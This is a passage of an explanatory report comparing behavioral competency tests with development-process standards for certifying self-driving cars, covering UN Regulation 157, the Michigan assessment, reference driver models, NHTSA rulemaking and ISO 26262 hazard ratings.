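# Behavioral Competency Standards and Process Standards for Certifying Autonomous Systems

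## What a certificate for an autonomous system has to show

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person controlling it from moment to moment, such as a driverless taxi or software that reads medical scans for signs of disease. Before such a system goes into use, regulators and buyers usually want assurance that it is safe enough, and a certificate formally records that assurance. People disagree about what evidence should support a certificate. A certifier can test how the system behaves in defined situations, audit how its developer built and checked it, or review the developer's structured argument for why it is safe. Most schemes combine these approaches, but they differ considerably in which one they rely on most.

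Cars have produced much of the argument, because for human-driven cars legislators could split the problem in two.

### The car and its driver

In the United States, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety agency, regulates vehicles and their equipment, and the states regulate human drivers. NHTSA's *Automated driving systems 2.0 best practices for state legislatures* recommended keeping this division largely unchanged for automated vehicles. Vehicle approval applies to a design, so if one vehicle brakes as the rules require, others built to the same design should too, whereas a license applies to one person and requires a short exam. *Driver's licenses for self-driving cars* (2015), by Michael Sivak and Brandon Schoettle of the University of Michigan, lists three things that most licensing tests check: eyesight, knowledge of the traffic rules,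 and the motor skills of driving. Examiners do not inspect how the driver's brain reaches its decisions.

An automated driving system is both part of the car and its driver. Browne (2017), in *Self-Driving Cars*, pointed out that this breaks the American split between federal and state rules, since the company that makes the car now also operates it. Under the British proposals in the Law Commission's *Legal reforms to allow safe introduction of automated vehicles announced*, whoever sits at the wheel would not have to answer for the car's driving while an authorized self-driving feature is on. The company that obtained the authorization would face regulatory sanctions if something went wrong. SCL's *Law Commissions publish results of automated vehicles project* describes two steps for a vehicle, a technical approval and then a new authorization to drive itself. The dispute is over what the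 applicant must show at the second step.

Sivak and Schoettle wanted a licensing test for self-driving vehicles. They reasoned that because sensors, maps and software differ between manufacturers, performance on the road will differ too, as it does among human drivers. Nine years later, Henry Liu, an engineer at the same university, made a similar proposal. Fortune (2024) reported that Liu wanted a self-driving vehicle to show that it could turn left at an intersection without a green arrow, stop at a stop sign, and detect and yield to a small pedestrian. Liu conceded that no test could prevent every crash, but the purpose was to keep incompetent vehicles off the road, as the driving exam does with people.

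The software safety engineer Philip Koopman thinks the analogy leaves out half of the licensing system. A twelve-year-old who drives superbly still can't get a license, because the law also sets a minimum age. In *A driver test for self driving cars*, Koopman (2016) treats that age as a rough proxy for maturity, which includes noticing that something is wrong, improvising when something strange happens, and allowing for other people's bad days. Advocates of automation reply that software never drives drunk and that a whole fleet can learn from one car's experience. Koopman accepts that this could help, but says that avoiding stupid mistakes is not the same as having good judgment. Engineers have found that they cannot judge the quality of other life-critical software without looking at how rigorously it was developed, and Koopman would use that rigor in place of the minimum age.

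Koopman was criticizing an exam of a few minutes, or at most an hour, and testers have since gone well beyond that. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proposes testing each driving skill at several levels of risk, then running the system in simulated traffic to estimate how often it crashes. The point about age still applies to the longer exam, though. An examiner who passes a teenager assumes many things the exam doesn't test, such as that someone who stops for a man in a raincoat will also stop for a woman with a stroller. Nobody has the same everyday grounds for assuming such things about software. Every car in a fleet also runs the same software, so one mistaken pass puts the same fault into thousands of cars.

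### Standards, approvals and declarations

A standard is a document that sets requirements for a product, a test method or a way of working. Conformity assessment means checking whether something meets those requirements, by testing, inspection or audit. Certification is the formal statement that it does. In strict usage, an independent body makes that statement, but American vehicle law also uses the word for a manufacturer's own declaration. Many standards are voluntary until a law, regulator or contract makes them binding.

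Under type approval, an authority must approve a design before the manufacturer may sell it. As the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission explain in their joint report on automated vehicles, the authority tests production samples and evaluates the manufacturer's arrangements for keeping later vehicles the same as the samples. So even the traditional regime included some assessment of process. After approval, the manufacturer may build the type in unlimited numbers as long as the vehicles keep meeting the requirements. When the commissions wrote, 56 countries approved vehicles under a 1958 UN agreement, which sets the terms on which they recognize one another's approvals.

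The United States uses self-certification. The manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, and NHTSA checks afterward, with power to investigate defects and require a remedy. NHTSA (2020), in a notice seeking comment on a safety framework for automated driving, describes its existing standards as performance-based and objective, with precise and repeatable test procedures. Manufacturers that certify their own vehicles need to know in advance what counts as a pass, so the rules have to make that clear. Jonathan Morrison, the head of the agency, wants objective rules on automated driving for the same reason. He said in Bloomberg News' *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push* (2026) that the manufacturer should "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements." Manufacturers would find it much harder to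 certify that they meet a requirement to have a sound safety culture.

American developers don't need a special federal certificate to put an automated vehicle on the road. Smith explains in *Here's Where Federal Automated Driving Law Stands* that, apart from minor funding provisions, Congress had passed no law specific to automated driving by the end of the Biden administration. Companies lawfully deployed automated vehicles under existing statutes. Some states also require permits.

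### What an automated driving system is

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together can perform the entire dynamic driving task for a sustained period. This task includes steering, accelerating, braking, and detecting and responding to objects and events, but not choosing the destination.

SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines the usual scale of automation, which has six levels. At Level 0 the person does the driving. At Level 1 the car assists with either steering or speed, and at Level 2 with both, while the driver keeps watch. SAE International counts only Levels 3 to 5 as an automated driving system (ADS). Inside Autonomous Vehicles' *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* explains that a Level 3 user must be ready to take over when prompted, perhaps with a few seconds' notice,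 whereas Levels 4 and 5 never need a takeover. Level 4 works only under certain conditions, while Level 5 works wherever a person could drive. Waymo's robotaxis are at Level 4 (Božović, 2026, *If Waymo cars are Level 4 automation*). The levels describe how the person and the car divide the driving, and they don't measure safety. A Level 4 shuttle, for example, might only drive around one campus at walking pace.

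An ADS's operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions under which it can drive itself. The developer may limit the ODD by geography, time of day, type of road or weather. Sivak and Schoettle's licensing scheme allowed similar limits. A manufacturer that trusted its cars in all conditions except night and snow could take a restricted test, receive a provisional license that excluded both, and apply for the full license after an upgrade. Any certificate for an ADS needs the same kind of limits, because driving well in Phoenix sunshine is very little evidence that a car can drive well in Michigan in January.

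Inside that boundary, testers work with scenarios. A scenario is a described sequence of events with parameters such as speeds and distances. Liu and colleagues write a driving environment as

x = [s(0), u(0), u(1), …, u(k)]

where s(0) gives everyone's starting position, speed and heading, and each u gives the actions of the other road users at one time step. A scenario is a simplified environment, with fewer road users and a shorter stretch of road and time. The actions of the ADS do not appear in the list, because the test exists to find them out.

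### Stopping for a pedestrian

Suppose an ADS must stop for a child who steps out from behind a parked van.

A behavioral standard would treat this as a behavioral competency, an observable ability that the system must show under stated conditions. The tester pulls a child-sized dummy into the road while the car approaches at, say, 40 km/h, and the car passes if it stops without contact. Whether it can stop in time depends on how far away the dummy is when it appears. At 40 km/h a car covers about 11 meters a second. If the system reacts in half a second and brakes at 7 meters per second squared, it needs a little over 14 meters to stop. A human driver who took a second and a half to react would need about 25. A test at 20 meters would therefore require the system to outperform that human, and neither could pass a test at 10 meters. To choose a fair distance, the rule-maker needs a reference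 driver model, which is a formula or simulation of a competent human driver used as a benchmark for the machine.

A process standard sets how the developer must work, and an auditor could apply one without ever seeing the car move. ISO 26262 covers functional safety, including whether an electrical or software fault could stop the braking command from reaching the brakes. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), which concerns systems that work as built but were never good enough for the job. For example, a camera may work perfectly while the program that uses its images fails to recognize a child in a Halloween costume. The auditor looks for records showing that the developer identified these hazards, ranked them, designed against them and repeated the checks after each software change. On this view, track tests play a smaller role. Koopman describes testing as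 a way to confirm that the engineering process did what the engineers thought it did.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. Here the developer would claim that the car poses no unreasonable risk to people on foot within its ODD. Narrower claims would support that one: the car detects children at a sufficient distance, brakes in time, and slows down where parked vehicles block its view. Test results and audit records would serve as evidence for each. The reviewer looks for claims that the evidence does not support. If the ODD includes night driving but all the detection figures come from daytime footage, the developer has not shown that the car detects children in the dark, even if it did well in the noon test with the dummy. The standard UL 4600 gives methods for assessing safety cases.

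In 2020, NHTSA divided the measures differently, into engineering measures, such as metrics, thresholds and test procedures, and process measures, which included functional safety, SOTIF and UL 4600. Grouping those three together is reasonable because audits and safety cases both depend on documents from the developer. But an auditor checks whether the developer did the prescribed work, while a reviewer of a safety case has to judge whether the conclusion follows, since a developer can do all of that work and still argue badly from the results.

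### Rules on means, results and management

Regulators of food, factories and pollution have faced a similar choice. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) sorts rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which government intervenes. Technology-based rules specify equipment or steps to follow. Performance-based rules specify the result and let firms decide how to reach it, an idea that *Performance-Based Regulation* (2003) traces to the Code of Hammurabi. Management-based rules apply at the planning stage and require the firm to find its own hazards, choose controls, monitor them and correct what goes wrong. For the child behind the van, a technology-based rule might require a particular sensor, a performance-based rule would set the dummy test, and a management-based rule would require the hazard analysis and an organization able to act on it.

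American food safety rules are an example of the management kind. Meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which is a poor way to find microbes. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules requiring meat and poultry firms to chart their production, identify the points where they could control a hazard, set their own limit for each point and keep records. Inspectors can review a firm's plan and records and take their own samples, but they do not have to approve the plan beforehand.

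Coglianese and Lazer argue that the kind of rule that suits an industry depends on two conditions. The first is whether government can measure the outcome it cares about, or a well-correlated proxy, at reasonable cost. If it can, performance-based rules are workable and generally cheaper than rules on means, because firms can look for the least costly solution. The second is whether firms have similar operations and fairly stable technology. If they do, government can work out one good method and require every firm to use it. Where outcomes are hard to measure and firms differ, both kinds of rule work less well, and the case for management-based rules is strongest.

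Driverless cars look like that last situation, at least before deployment. Anyone can count crashes afterward, but serious ones are so rare that a meaningful estimate would require billions of miles of driving, according to Liu and colleagues. A regulator who wants an answer sooner has to use a proxy such as the dummy test, and much of the disagreement about behavioral standards is about how well the proxies track real crashes. In 2020, NHTSA worried that a premature standard might use the wrong metric and create a false sense of security. The firms also differ in their sensors and software, and updates are frequent. The theory would support the opposite conclusion if someone showed that a manageable set of tests predicts crash rates.

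Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits of management-based rules potential ones, because a firm may write an excellent plan and not carry it out. Massachusetts, for example, required heavy users of toxic chemicals to plan reductions but not to follow their plans. It is also unclear what counts as good management, so the regulator has to get involved at more stages of the firm's work than a simple output test would require.

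In June 2026 the UN's vehicle forum adopted rules that rely more on safety management, safety cases and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). In the United States, NHTSA instead foresees objective and repeatable tests of behavioral competencies in its July agenda, quoted in Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). The two approaches overlap, however. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that the UN rules also require systems to drive at least as well as a competent human, and Venable's *The On-Ramp* (2026) reports that NHTSA is preparing guidance on safety cases.

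## The case for testing behavior

The basic argument for behavioral tests is that other road users have to deal with how a car drives, whatever is in its developer's records. Liu and colleagues give the example of a driver who cuts in sharply ahead of an automated car. Even if every sensor works and the software detects the other car accurately, the automated car can still make a poor decision, such as braking so hard that the driver behind runs into it. It may also have helped cause the problem by lingering in the blind spot of the driver who cut in. Liu and colleagues define behavioral safety as the absence of unreasonable risk from decisions like these, and they argue that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 do not address it.

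ISO 21448 is broad enough to cover software that brakes too hard. But an auditor who applies that standard checks whether the developer looked for such problems, while a tester checks whether the car has them. The tester also doesn't need the code or other trade secrets, so an outside laboratory can run the same test on a car that relies on cameras and on a competitor's car that measures distances with lasers.

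Liu and colleagues also cite a study in which over 90% of automated vehicle crashes happened with no unusual road conditions and no dangerous behavior beforehand. This suggests that many crashes occur in situations a tester could list in advance. It doesn't show that ordinary conditions are especially dangerous, since most driving happens in them.

### From 28 competencies to an industry method

The best-known list comes from California PATH, a transportation research program at the University of California, Berkeley. Its researchers drew up 28 competencies for automated vehicles, including merging at high speed, navigating a roundabout, and responding to work zones and people directing traffic. The US Department of Transportation adopted the list in its Federal Automated Vehicles Policy of 2016, which was voluntary guidance. In its 2017 safety report, Waymo added 19 more, such as responding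 to animals, railroad crossings and school buses.

Those lists named skills without setting pass marks. A car was supposed to respond to a school bus, but the entry gave no stopping distance, approach speed or acceptable failure rate. The skills were well chosen. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and that it faced scrutiny because its cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Both skills had been on the lists since 2017 or earlier, but regulators had no federal test for either.

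NHTSA took a step toward such tests in 2018 with a framework that defines each test case by the maneuver, the ODD, the objects and events that the system must respond to, and any failure that the tester introduces. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry group, later built on that framework. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for Evaluation of Behavioral Competencies* (2021) provides a shared vocabulary, a basic set of behaviors and a way to derive metrics for them. Under this practice, assessing competencies gives only a "directional indication" of safety and a starting point for further assessment, and the manufacturer uses the results in its safety case. A pass is therefore one piece of evidence rather than permission to drive, as it would be in a licensing test.

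### How a competency becomes a test

A phrase like "respond to a vehicle cutting in" is too loose to test. *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and Hurtado, 2026) separates three terms that people often mix up. A maneuver is a physical control action, such as braking. A behavior is an action with a goal, such as changing lanes to avoid an obstacle. A competency is a behavior with specified conditions and success criteria, such as changing lanes in rain at 105 km/h with a two-second gap in the target lane.

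Three engineers at the self-driving truck company Torc Robotics list 21 competencies for highways, cities and freight hubs. They call the list illustrative, one of many ways to divide up driving. They combine each behavior with the features of the operational design domain (ODD), the conditions in which the system is designed to drive, to produce families of scenarios. A lane change, for instance, needs a larger minimum gap in rain, fog or darkness, so each condition produces its own version of the test.

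UN Regulation 157 shows the whole sequence for one behavior, automated lane keeping. The systems it covers drive a car within its lane on roads that, according to the text on MarkLines, exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic.

| Step | What the rule-maker decides | Cut-in under the original Regulation 157 |
|---|---|---|
| ODD | Where and when the system drives | Divided roads without pedestrians or cyclists, at up to 60 km/h |
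| Behavior | What the system has to achieve | Avoid hitting a vehicle that moves into its lane |
| Scenario | Who does what, and in what order | A slower vehicle in the next lane moves across while keeping its speed |
| Parameters | Which quantities vary | Closing speed, gap, and how long the sideways movement is visible |
| Metric | What the instruments measure | Time to collision as the vehicle enters the lane, and whether the vehicles touch |
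| Pass mark | What counts as success | No collision whenever the time to collision exceeds a threshold |

### The cut-in rule in numbers

Time to collision (TTC) is the gap between two vehicles divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Under the regulation's original text, the system must avoid a collision if

TTC > v_rel / (2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v_rel is the closing speed. The clock starts when the intruding vehicle's front tire is 0.3 meters past the lane marking. The version on Lexploria includes two further conditions. The intruder must keep a steady speed, lower than that of the automated car, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds before the tire reaches that point.

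The formula follows from school physics. Suppose the automated car does nothing for a delay t, then brakes steadily at a rate b until it matches the intruder's speed. It closes v_rel × t meters during the delay and another v_rel² / (2b) while braking, and it avoids contact if the gap is larger than the sum. Dividing that sum by v_rel gives a minimum TTC of t + v_rel / (2b), which is the regulation's formula with a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 m/s².

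At a closing speed of 10 m/s, or 36 km/h, the threshold is 10/12 + 0.35, or about 1.18 seconds, which corresponds to a gap of 11.8 meters. The system therefore has to avoid a crash if the intruder enters the lane 13 meters ahead, but this clause doesn't require it to if the intruder enters 10 meters ahead. The corresponding gap is 3.8 meters at a closing speed of 5 m/s and 24 meters at 15 m/s.

The delay sounds too short for a human because it excludes the time, at least 0.72 seconds, when the system can already see the intruder drifting. Counting that time, the system has at least 1.07 seconds between the first visible movement and the last moment to brake.

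Any competent laboratory can apply this rule using the two speeds, the gap and a way to detect contact, and two laboratories that measure the same run should reach the same verdict. But this clarity makes the rule narrow. A system that ignored every drifting car until the last permitted moment and then braked hard would pass, although passengers would dislike it and a careful driver would have slowed earlier. The formula also assumes a road surface that allows braking at 6 m/s², which an icy road does not.

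GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records later amendments, in force since January 2023, that raised the regulation's top speed to 130 km/h and added lane changes. Cut-ins are only one of three critical scenarios that Alms describes in the regulation. The others are cut-outs, in which the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a slower one in front of it, and braking by the vehicle ahead.

### Choosing a human to compare with

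A pass mark for a cut-in test must separate crashes that a driver could have prevented from those that nobody could. Regulation 157 offers two reference driver models as guidance. The first, from the Japanese car makers' association, describes a "competent and careful" driver. This driver does nothing until the other vehicle crosses a threshold, such as a set distance from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, and brakes hard.

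Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre objected that good drivers anticipate trouble and slow down a little before it becomes an emergency. They proposed the second model, the Fuzzy Safety Model, which uses fuzzy logic to treat danger as a matter of degree. Its imaginary driver brakes gently for a mild risk and harder as the risk grows. This early braking can prevent some crashes that a driver who brakes either fully or not at all would not avoid.

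The choice of model therefore changes the pass mark. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) extended one of the reference models so that the driver could also swerve into another lane. This made the benchmark more demanding, especially for potential rear-end collisions with a large difference in speed. Some crashes that the braking-only model would classify as unpreventable become preventable when the modeled driver can swerve. Even reaction time varies between benchmarks. The Japanese model takes a total of 1.15 seconds to start braking, while Liu and colleagues use 1.5 seconds as a typical human delay. At a closing speed of 10 m/s, the gap shrinks by another 3.5 meters during the longer delay.

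Waymo built its own driver model, called NIEON, which stands for "non-impaired, with eyes always on the conflict." The model's response time depends on how quickly events depart from what a driver would expect. In 2022 Waymo reported on reconstructions of fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, in which it replaced the driver who had to respond, first with the model and then with its own software. The model avoided 62.5% of the crashes, and the software avoided 75%. NIEON is a stricter benchmark than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or distracted. But Waymo designed both the benchmark and the software that beat it, so a regulator would want someone else to check the model against human data.

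The UN's 2026 rules require an ADS to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human, but they leave open how to measure this. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026), the United Kingdom proposed in May that manufacturers explain how they determine and apply this level. They could use reference drivers or a behavior-based approach, and they would have to account for national differences. This flexibility lets each manufacturer propose its own benchmark, and a company would prefer one that its car can beat.

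### The Michigan assessment

In a detailed two-part study from 2026, Liu and colleagues at the University of Michigan tried to turn these ideas into a complete examination. Their Behavioral Competency Test examines skills one by one, and their Driving Intelligence Test is a drive in simulated traffic.

Liu and colleagues chose 14 city driving skills for the competency test, including following another car, turning left across traffic and responding to a pedestrian who crosses outside a crosswalk. The skills cover crash types that made up 63.3% of all reported crashes in Washtenaw County, Michigan, in 2021. They acknowledge that the 14 skills may not represent all city driving and say that testers can add more.

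Each skill then needed a set of cases. For cut-ins, the team extracted 11,701 examples from a public dataset of recorded driving, which showed what combinations of gap and relative speed occur in real traffic. They graded each combination by the deceleration that the automated car would need to avoid a crash:

| Risk level for cut-ins | Deceleration needed |
|---|---|
| Trivial | Up to 0.27 m/s² |
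| Low | 0.27 to 1.96 m/s² |
| Medium | 1.96 to 4.41 m/s² |
| High | 4.41 to 7.06 m/s² |
| Infeasible | More than 7.06 m/s² |

The boundaries come from data on human driving. A medium-risk case calls for harder braking than about 90% of the responses in the data, and a high-risk case for harder braking than about 99%. The upper limit is roughly the hardest braking tires can deliver on a dry road. The testers skipped cases too trivial to be informative and cases no car could pass.

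This scale can also measure how strict Regulation 157 is. A cut-in exactly on the UN boundary, at a closing speed of 8 m/s, requires steady braking of about 3.9 m/s² from the moment the other vehicle enters the lane, which falls within Michigan's medium band. The Michigan test starts timing slightly earlier, at the first sideways movement, so the same cut-in would rate as even easier. At city speeds, the Michigan test includes cut-ins considerably harder than any the UN clause requires a system to handle.

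No one can test every combination of gap and speed, so the researchers needed a rule for how many cases are enough. They assumed that a system that passes one case will probably also pass similar cases nearby. The size of this neighborhood shrinks as the risk grows:

γ(c) = 1 / δ(c)

Here δ(c) is the risk of case c, and γ(c) is the radius of the region around it that a pass covers. One easy case can cover a wide region, while hard cases must be close together. The testers add cases until the covered regions give a confidence of 95%. When they applied the method, they set the probability of no hidden failure near a passed case to 1. The 95% therefore describes how much of the range the passed cases cover if the software behaves consistently between them, a condition that critics of finite testing dispute.

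The procedure produced 783 cases, 36 of them for cut-ins. This kind of software can react differently to the same situation, so the testers ran every case three times. A collision in any run meant failing that skill, and failing any skill meant failing the whole test.

They tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source Level 4 system popular with researchers. It passed the tests for 6 of the 14 skills. It hit a pedestrian crossing away from a crosswalk in 79% of cases, an oncoming vehicle that strayed into its lane in 71%, and a vehicle turning left in front of it in 56%. Yet it had no collisions in 50 cases with a pedestrian at a crosswalk, so an examiner who tested only the crosswalk would have concluded that the system handled pedestrians well.

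The testers had also bypassed the system's perception software and fed it the exact positions of everyone around it. It hit those pedestrians even with this information, a kind of failure that a check of its sensors would miss. Because the perception software was bypassed, the tests did not measure whether the system can spot a child between parked vans.

Some of the passes also involved poor driving. The system reacted too strongly to cut-ins in 81% of cases. Liu and colleagues recorded this separately and noted that needlessly hard or early braking can cause rear-end crashes, but their pass mark counts only collisions. A regulator who used the same pass mark would certify systems that overreact, as long as they avoided collisions.

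### Estimating a crash rate in simulated traffic

The Driving Intelligence Test has to solve a different problem, the rarity of crashes. The researchers first built a simulation of Mcity, the university's test town, with simulated drivers who make human mistakes. These drivers crashed 2.93 times per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan's crash data. A system that drove as well as they did would average over 300,000 miles between crashes, and the testers would learn nothing from nearly all of that driving.

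They therefore made the surrounding traffic more dangerous and corrected for it afterward, with a method called importance sampling. The estimated crash rate is

P(A) ≈ (1/n) × Σ W(xᵢ) × P(A | xᵢ), with W(x) = P(x) / q(x)

Here A is a crash, n is the number of test runs, P(x) is how likely the traffic in run x would be in reality, and q(x) is how likely the testers have made it. Suppose a driver runs a red light in one of every 10,000 real encounters and the testers raise that to one in ten. They then count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash. The testers see many more crashes, but the estimate stays correct on average.

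After about 3,500 laps, Autoware.Universe had an estimated rate of 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, or one every 332 miles. That is about 1,000 times the human rate.

The laps also exposed faults that nobody had thought to look for. In one small roundabout, the system froze when another car edged in at a particular relative position. The researchers reported this to Autoware's developers, who fixed it. The system also did not yield to aggressive drivers when it had the right of way, so it crashed into them. The competency test had pointed to a similar weakness, with collisions in 46% of cases where another vehicle merged into a roundabout.

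On the physical track, the researchers ran the competency test on a Tesla Model 3 with version 12.5.5 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software. They used a dummy car and a dummy child on low robotic platforms that a car can drive over without damage. The Tesla passed all ten cases, which involved left-turning vehicles and pedestrians away from a crosswalk, two of the skills that Autoware had failed in simulation. The researchers present these runs as a demonstration that the method works on a commercial car, but ten cases are far too few to certify anything.

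The study shows that an outside group can test a car without its developer's help and identify a system that drives badly. Autoware.Universe was an easy case, though, and Liu and colleagues say it may not match commercial systems such as Waymo's. Regulators will mostly evaluate cars that pass nearly every test. To show that the tests are useful for those cars, someone would have to compare the scores of several commercial systems with their later crash rates.

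### Why American law favors tests

Behavioral tests have a legal advantage in the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) explains that the agency began work on performance requirements for automated driving in March 2026 and expects to produce one or more federal safety standards. By statute, such a standard must serve a real safety need, be workable and set objective requirements. The test procedures must also allow a manufacturer to make sure that its vehicle complies.

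Courts have enforced the demand for objectivity. In *Chrysler v. Department of Transportation* (1972), a federal appeals court sent back a standard on automatic crash protection because NHTSA had specified the test dummy too loosely for manufacturers to rely on the results. A cut-in formula with two speeds and a distance could pass such a review, but a requirement for a thorough hazard analysis probably could not, because two honest auditors may disagree about what counts as thorough. A test can therefore give manufacturers the certainty that Jonathan Morrison wants for them.

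NHTSA is planning a rule on behavioral competencies (RIN 2127-AM99). According to its entry in the federal regulatory agenda, the agency would choose tests for each competency, as well as metrics to predict safety outcomes and track them once cars are on the road. If it did this well, it could check whether its tests predict crashes. The agenda classifies the rule as deregulatory because a uniform federal assessment would offer developers an alternative to what the entry calls a patchwork of state laws.

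The rule is still at a very early stage. NHTSA plans to issue an advance notice, which asks for comments before the agency proposes any text. The agenda scheduled the notice for October 2026, but NHTSA does not appear to have published it by early December. Morrison told Bloomberg, in the interview Claims Journal carried, that officials want to finish before President Trump's term ends.

Liu has argued that developers should welcome this kind of rule. In an interview for *Self-driving cars should be required to pass a driver's test like humans* (Krisher, 2024), he said that a company confident enough to deploy on a large scale should find a basic test easy, and that cities would be less resistant to cars that had passed one. He also noted that Europe and China already had basic third-party tests.

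NHTSA is considering more than tests. It voted for the UN rules in June 2026, and it is updating its voluntary guidance on automated driving for the first time since 2017. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a paper the agency submitted to the UN's working group in October, the guidance may include chapters on safety management systems and safety cases as well as behavioral competencies. The agency therefore seems willing to recommend good processes and arguments while it looks for test results it can enforce.

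### The complaint that nobody has set a pass mark

The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), whose members build most of the vehicles sold in the United States, raised a serious objection in February when it told NHTSA that "behavioral competency" has no clear method of measurement. It asked how anyone would assess a competency, what would count as a pass, and which authority would decide. It also complained that the text defined no baseline for the "competent and careful" driver and gave no way to show that a system had reached it.

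The Alliance was commenting on the draft UN regulation, months before NHTSA's agenda entry, and it criticized process rules at least as sharply. It argued that they set no minimum level of safety performance and depend on the judgment of whoever applies them, even when a third party does the review. It asked instead for objective metrics and scenario-based acceptance criteria, which NHTSA's planned rule would have to supply. The objection is therefore mainly to competencies without numbers, and it applies fully to the early lists.

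Regulation 157 and the Michigan assessment both show that rule-makers can set numerical thresholds, and how much judgment this takes. Liu and colleagues took some of their boundaries between cautious and aggressive driving from traffic laws and studies of human drivers, but they describe the rest as "engineering calibrations" for their own vehicle and cases. A research team can change such figures in its next paper, but NHTSA would have to defend them against manufacturers whose cars had narrowly failed.

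Self-driving cars also make it harder to repeat a test exactly. A tester can hold an ordinary car at 40 km/h as it approaches the dummy, but an automated car chooses its own speed and may slow down because it has detected the parked vans. The Michigan team therefore measured each system's normal speed on the empty road and generated the test cases from that, so two cars could face different cases under the same rule. This is a sensible way to test driving, but a federal standard would have to specify how to generate the cases as well as how to score them. It would also have to specify the number of runs, since the same car may pass one run and fail another.

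Some competencies will be much easier to specify than others. For a stopped school bus, a rule could set how far away the car must stop and how long it must wait. Obeying traffic law in general is harder to specify because, as the Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out, American traffic laws vary from place to place and often call for discretion. A driver who edges over a solid line to get around a fallen branch has usually done the right thing, but it is hard to write an objective pass mark for that judgment. It is even harder to write one for deciding whether a man waving the car through a red light is a police officer.

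## The case for certifying the development process

A tester can run only the cases somebody has thought of, and some dangerous failures are too rare to turn up in any test program a developer could afford. For example, one car in a million may have a faulty solder joint, or a software bug may appear only when three unusual events happen within the same second. Supporters of process standards therefore rely on disciplined development to prevent such failures. Koopman argued that tests then serve mainly as confirmation.

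The argument is strongest for software. Schildbach (2018), in *On the Application of ISO 26262 in Control Design for Automated Vehicles*, points out that software does not fail at random, as chips can. It usually fails because someone wrote a bad requirement or a bug, and it can fail again whenever the same conditions return. A backup program protects a car much less than a backup chip does, because separate teams writing the same program tend to make the same mistakes. Engineers also can't test software as exhaustively as hardware. Schildbach concludes that the development process is the most important factor in software quality and that testing the finished product is not enough.

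A long record on the road can replace this process only in exceptional cases. ISO 26262 allows a "proven in use" argument for some components, but at the strictest safety level the record must show less than one incident per billion hours. A fleet of 100,000 cars, each driving 400 hours a year, would take 25 years to log a billion hours. Strictly speaking, the developer would also have to leave the component unchanged during that time, but automated driving software is updated often.

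### ISO 26262 from hazard to rating

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for functional safety, which means the absence of unreasonable risk from malfunctions of electrical and electronic systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) first published it in 2011, adapting IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics. Neither American nor European law directly requires it, according to Schildbach. But a manufacturer sued over a defect is in a better position if it can show that it followed industry best practice, so companies have a strong reason to comply.

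The process is V-shaped. On the way down, engineers turn hazards into safety goals, goals into requirements, and requirements into circuits and code. On the way up, they check each level of the finished product against the requirements set at that level on the way down.

The developer begins with an item definition, which describes what a function does and its limits, without saying how the hardware or software will do it. *Functional Safety Assessment of a Generic, Conventional, Hydraulic Braking System* (Becker, Arthur and Brewer, 2018), written for NHTSA, applies this early part of the process to ordinary brakes with antilock and stability control. The example is useful because an automated driving system depends on the same brakes.

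The next step is the hazard analysis and risk assessment, in which engineers list the ways the function could go wrong, then consider each one in different driving situations. Becker and colleagues built 201 situations from six variables, including speed, road surface and traffic, and identified nine vehicle-level hazards, including too little braking and unrequested braking.

The engineers then give each hazard three ratings in each situation:

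- **Severity** runs from S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening or fatal injuries.
- **Exposure** runs from E0 to E4 and describes how likely the vehicle is to be in that situation.
- **Controllability** runs from C0 to C3 and describes how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. C3 means that they would find it difficult or impossible.

Together the ratings determine an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A, the least demanding, to D, the most. The standard has a table for this, but Schildbach gives a shortcut that produces the same result. If none of the ratings is zero, add them up:

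S + E + C = 10 gives ASIL D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, and 7 gives A.

A lower total, or a zero for any rating, puts the hazard in the "quality management" (QM) class, for which the developer's normal engineering practices are enough. A hazard that could kill someone can therefore be classed as QM if the situation is very rare and drivers could easily deal with it.

### Rating an unwanted hard stop

Suppose a car on a highway suddenly brakes hard with nothing in front of it. A truck close behind could hit it and kill the occupants, so the severity is S3. Cars spend a lot of time in highway traffic, so the exposure is E4, which Becker and colleagues apply to situations that can take up more than 10% of driving time. The driver may be unable to release the brakes, and the truck driver has little time to react, so the controllability is C3. The three ratings add up to 10, which corresponds to ASIL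 D.

Becker and colleagues also assigned ASIL D to unintended deceleration. Lowering just one rating changes the result, as these illustrative cases show:

| Unwanted braking | S | E | C | Total | ASIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard, in ordinary highway traffic | 3 | 4 | 3 | 10 | D |
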